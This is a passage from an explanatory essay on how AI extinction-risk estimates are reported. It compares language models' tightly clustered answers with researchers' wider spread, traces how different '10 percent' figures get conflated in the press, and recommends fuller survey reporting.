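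The models' mean answer was 10.2 percent, well below the researchers' 18.3 percent. The difference is even clearer because the models' answers were close together. Only about one model in twenty answered more than 15.8 percent, while a quarter of the researchers answered at least 25 percent. The standard deviation was 4.6 points for the models, compared with 23 points for the researchers in 2023.

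Part of this contrast comes from averaging. Kauk used the mean of each model's five answers, which removes much of the random variation, while each researcher answered once. The published reliability figures allow a rough correction. Differences between models make up about 85 percent of the variance of these means, or 0.85 × 4.6² = 18 squared points, and the other 3.2 is random variation divided by five. A single answer from each model would have a variance of about 18 + 5 × 3.2 = 34 and a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

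The newer models agreed even more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for models released before 5 March 2026. But the upper ends of the newer models' intervals were higher, so stated uncertainty rose while disagreement fell. The typical estimate also rose with the price of the model, from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive.

Kauk warns that AI systems may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". This seems right, because the 241 models learned from overlapping collections of text and so are nothing like 241 independent experts. Someone who asks three chatbots about the risk will probably get an answer near 10 percent from each and could reasonably take that as confirmation. The study's title, which says that language models put the risk at 10 percent, describes the models fairly, but the same statement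 would be a poor description of any group of people in this section.

The study used one English prompt and default settings, so other wordings might produce more variety. Kauk also cautions that a model's output is not a belief.

### Five different 10 percents

By the autumn of 2026, several unrelated figures of 10 percent were in circulation.

| Source of the figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
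| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who said more than 10 percent | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Median of AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None |
| Median of 241 language models | The same | None |
| Median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if progress is rapid | More than a tenth of humanity killed within five years | 2100 |
| Cut-off in the Delphi study of AI risks | For example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years |

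The estimate that dominated headlines in September was one person's judgment, posted by Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as saying "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but its summary changes this to "this decade", which cuts the time by more than half. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also quotes the post correctly but then gives the deadline as 2030.

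Shendruk complains that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. The criticism is fair for a personal estimate, and no survey can measure the danger itself. But survey answers are data about what researchers think, and a reader who dismisses them along with Hubinger's post loses the only good evidence that concern extends beyond a few well-known people.

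In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues reported that experts gave 18 of 24 risks each a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned that cut-off into a forecast, reporting a 10 percent chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. NDTV's figure is too low however much the risks overlap, because the overall chance must be at least as high as that of the most likely single risk. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. The risks surely overlap a great deal, so 85 percent is far too high.

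Counting the risks above a cut-off can also exaggerate an improvement. With pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, the number above 10 percent fell from 18 to 5, but a risk that drops from 10.5 to 9.5 percent lowers the count as much as one that drops from 20 to 5 percent.

Headlines about policy can also create a majority by adding two answers together. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Slowing and stopping are quite different proposals, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people wanted a stop. In the December 2024 survey, which asked what global pace of AI development would make people most optimistic, 34 percent chose a slower pace, 34 percent a faster one and 29 percent the current one. Opinion may have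 shifted since then, but the two surveys' questions are too different to tell.

Portfolio.hu also cites another study, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with half the field giving a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, because someone can take a remote danger seriously and still worry more about things that are already happening.

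### The case for the median

Medians are still worth publishing. A median is easy to explain, and when answers are skewed it is closer than the mean to what an ordinary respondent thinks. When a question asks for a date, a single answer of "never" makes the mean undefined, but the median is still a date as long as fewer than half of respondents answer "never".

The median also depends only on which side of the middle each answer falls, not on how extreme it is. If someone who meant 30 percent types 100 by mistake, the median stays the same. But it can change when mistakes move answers from one side of the middle to the other. If 50 of the people who gave 5 percent or less in 2023 had carelessly typed 100, the mean would have risen from 16.2 to almost 20, and the median from 5 to 10.

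AI Impacts defends its earlier medians, which were 5 or 10 percent for every wording, by citing their stability, but that stability also means they don't reflect modest changes in opinion. The median for the general question was 5 percent in 2022 and 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, so a chart would show no change and then a sudden doubling, when opinion probably shifted modestly.

If there is room for only one number, the median is usually the least bad choice for describing the typical expert. The share of experts who answer at least 10 percent is better for tracking change, as long as the question's wording stays the same, because it moves in proportion to the number of experts who cross that threshold.

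### What a fuller report contains

Most of these problems disappear when readers can see the answers. A fuller report of a survey like this one needs only one chart and a short table.

- The chart shows every answer, one mark per person, on a scale that the caption names. Since percentage points squeeze the low answers together and logarithms have no place for zero, it is best to draw both versions and give the zeros a column of their own.
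- The table gives several quantiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A confidence interval for the median would warn readers when it is about to jump.
- It gives the share of people above several thresholds. Thresholds between the popular answers, such as 3, 7, 15 and 35 percent, make "at least" and "more than" mean the same thing.
- It counts the answers of exactly 0 and exactly 100, the blanks, and the people who declined to give a number.
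- It gives the exact wording of the question, with any deadline or assumption, the date of the answers, how the organisers chose the people they invited, and how many replied.

The date of the answers is easy to overlook. When the December 2024 results came out, the answers were 21 months old, and newspapers quoted them next to estimates made that week.

The report should also describe any processing between the raw answers and the published figure. Adamczewski stresses that the survey's averaged forecast of when machines will outperform people depends on many judgment calls. The extinction question needs no fitted curves, so its raw answers are easy to publish. AI Impacts has published them for 2023, so anyone can chart them.

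Even in one sentence, a journalist can do better than "researchers say there is a 10 percent chance". For the December 2024 survey, the sentence could be "About half of the AI researchers who answered gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, a quarter gave it 25 percent or more, and a quarter gave it 1 percent or less." If there is room for a second sentence, it should say that nine out of ten of those invited did not reply.
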